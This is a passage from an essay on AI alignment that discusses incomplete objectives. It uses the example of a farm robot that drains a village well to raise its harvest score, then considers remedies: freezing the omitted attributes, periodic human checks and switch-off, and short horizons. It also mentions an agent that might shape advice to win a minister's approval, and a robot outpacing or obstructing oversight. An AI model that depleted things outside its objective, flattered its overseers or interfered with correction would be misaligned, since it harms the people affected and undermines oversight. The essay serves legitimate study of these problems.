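| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
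| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The robot starts in the top row, and its first change benefits everyone. At a harvest of 3, people are as well off as they were at the start. Each further step leaves them worse off while raising the robot's score. A farmer who judged the robot by its early results would have been pleased.

The harm depends on how far the well can fall. If a layer of rock stops the robot from lowering it below 0, people end up with a utility of 0.94, a moderate loss. If it can fall to −4, they end up with −14. The harm also depends on the shape of U. If people valued the two attributes at a constant rate, so that U were x + y, every row would have a utility of 4 and the robot would do no harm. The theorem's condition excludes this case, because people would accept any harvest and any well that added up to 4.

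### Two remedies

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting levels, and the objective correctly scores the others given those levels, any gain for the robot is an equal gain for the person. On the farm, though, keeping the well at 3 leaves the harvest at 1, because all the available water is already in use. The robot could still help by finding unused water, for example by mending a leaking pipe.

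It is difficult to get a robot to protect a long and partly unknown list of things. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to do this without writing the list, by penalizing side effects, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect reliable versions to remain hard to build.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This isn't enough if the robot can destroy a large amount of one thing for a tiny gain in another, since it might do so before the next check. In the worst case, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off immediately and gaining nothing.

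Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, which means it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it uses. The person should then give the robot an objective made up of the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource. They prove that, close to the present state, whenever an efficient robot with such an objective gains, the person gains too. At the start, the harvest has a sensitivity of about 0.35 and the well about 0.09, so the farmer should ask for a bigger harvest. When both attributes reach 2, their sensitivities are equal at about 0.17, and the farmer should stop the robot.

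This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. If it pumps one unit a month and the farmer checks every month, she can stop it at the best point. If it pumps five units between checks, the well is at −2 when she returns. The robot also mustn't interfere with her ability to change its objective.

Combining the remedies could in theory produce the best possible outcome. At each check, the person would give the robot the most and least sensitive attributes to trade off, and the robot would hold everything else fixed. But in all of these results, the person sees the full state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters. A farmer who couldn't measure the well, for example, wouldn't know when to stop the robot.

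### When indifference uses things up

The farm robot drains the village's well out of indifference rather than hostility, because its objective assigns value to water on the fields but not to water in the well. How often indifference leads to such outcomes depends on how closely real tasks resemble the model.

The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. That is reasonable for a farm and a well that draw on the same groundwater, or for posts that compete for a user's attention. It is much less reasonable for a lake in Peru and a robot mending a gate in Norway. Turner's universe in two halves is the extreme case, since the halves share nothing. The model also assumes that the robot continues until no further gain is possible, but a robot that has mended a gate may have little reason to continue.

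A short horizon provides less protection than one might expect. Suppose that each day the farm robot counts only that day's harvest. If pumping one unit raises that day's harvest, it pumps one unit every day, and after a week the harvest is at 8 and the well at −4. The short horizon removes the robot's reason to plan a takeover of the village's water supply, but the robot still has a reason to pump another unit each day.

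The theorem applies to any incomplete objective, including one that covers the whole planet but leaves out, say, privacy. The gaps in a local objective are more predictable because its designers deliberately left out whatever is far away, hidden or delayed. They therefore know in advance where to look for damage, though people are also slowest to notice damage there.

### Leaving the wider aims to people

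The best argument for accepting the loss is that one agent doesn't need all of a person's aims. People can keep the wider aims themselves and give the agent one part of the work. They choose the task, check the result and weigh whatever the agent ignores. They already do this with simple machines such as dishwashers, and they accept that these machines have no aims concerning the climate.

An employer (the principal) has to set incentives for an employee (the agent) whose actions the employer can't fully observe. Economists call the general difficulty the *principal–agent problem*, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes it as closely related to specifying rewards for AI. Contracts never cover everything, and most still work, but a human employee brings concerns that the contract leaves out. A plumber whose contract covers only the leak won't usually drain the water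 into the flat below, because he would think it wrong, or at least fear for his reputation. A designer who removes an agent's concern for everything outside its task also removes this protection, so the person in charge has to foresee and check more than they would with a plumber.

A robot that repairs a faulty boiler valve needs no opinion on whether the house should have a gas boiler. The repair takes an afternoon and a few parts. By evening the householder can tell whether the house is warm, and if the repair fails she can have it done again. She decides whether to keep a gas boiler, and she can take her concern for the climate into account then. Giving the robot its own opinion on that decision might make it less willing to do as she asked.

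Even a repair can have effects that appear years later. A cheap seal and a good one both hold on the first evening, but the cheap one will fail in two years and the good one in 20. A robot that values only that evening's result has no reason to choose the better seal if it is harder to fit. Manufacturers know from long experience which seals last, so the householder can specify the part and check today that the robot used it, instead of giving the robot an aim about the next 20 years.

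This suggests that the division of work is reasonable under three conditions. People must be able to judge the result from what they can see now, either directly or because past experience connects it to later outcomes. The agent's work should draw little on things outside its objective, and mistakes should be noticed while someone can still correct them. The loss may then be small, though the MONA experiments don't show how large it is on ordinary tasks.

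### Tasks whose results come too late

Climate policy meets few of these conditions. Greenhouse gases affect the whole world for many decades, and nobody can repeat those decades to check whether a policy was right. A restricted agent could still design a turbine blade or look for leaks in a gas pipeline, because people can test the results within months. But it would have no reason to care whether its advice on a carbon tax served people 50 years later. If its reward came from a minister's approval, it would have a reason to give advice that the minister found convincing. It would give people very little help with the main question, which is how to weigh costs now against harm later.

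With nuclear waste, almost everything that matters happens after any practical horizon. Suppose an agent has to choose between a steel container that costs 1 and a copper one that costs 3. Both are certain to pass a one-year leak test, but the steel one will leak after 500 years. An agent that counts only cost and first-year leaks chooses steel. Making the penalty for a leak a million times larger wouldn't change this, because neither container leaks in the first year.

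*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses a related mismatch between the interests of an agent and those of the person it works for. When the agent's activity ends, it bears none of the later consequences, much as a shareholder with limited liability doesn't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts. In the paper's example, an AI assistant expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. Nothing after that point matters to the assistant, but the user may still have to live with the effects of a disruptive answer. The paper concludes that penalising bad outcomes doesn't effectively discourage them under these conditions.

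The engineers could instead require copper, just as the householder specified a seal. The agent would then save money on whatever the requirement left out, perhaps the quality of the welds or the dryness of the surrounding rock. The engineers could add requirements for these too, but only if someone thought of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people watch the results and revise the objective, would need people to still be watching in 500 years.

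Unlike the assistant's user, who suffers the consequences and can complain, the people who will live near the waste can't rate the agent's work, switch it off or refuse to pay for it. Their interests count only if people alive today care about an outcome they themselves will never observe, as with the spaceship. Christiano and colleagues' chain of later judges would bring future opinions into the decision, but only by giving the AI a long-term objective. If the agent stays restricted, concern for future people has to come entirely from its supervisors. They may find it hard to keep choosing copper when the agent can show them, correctly, that steel passes every test for a third of the price.
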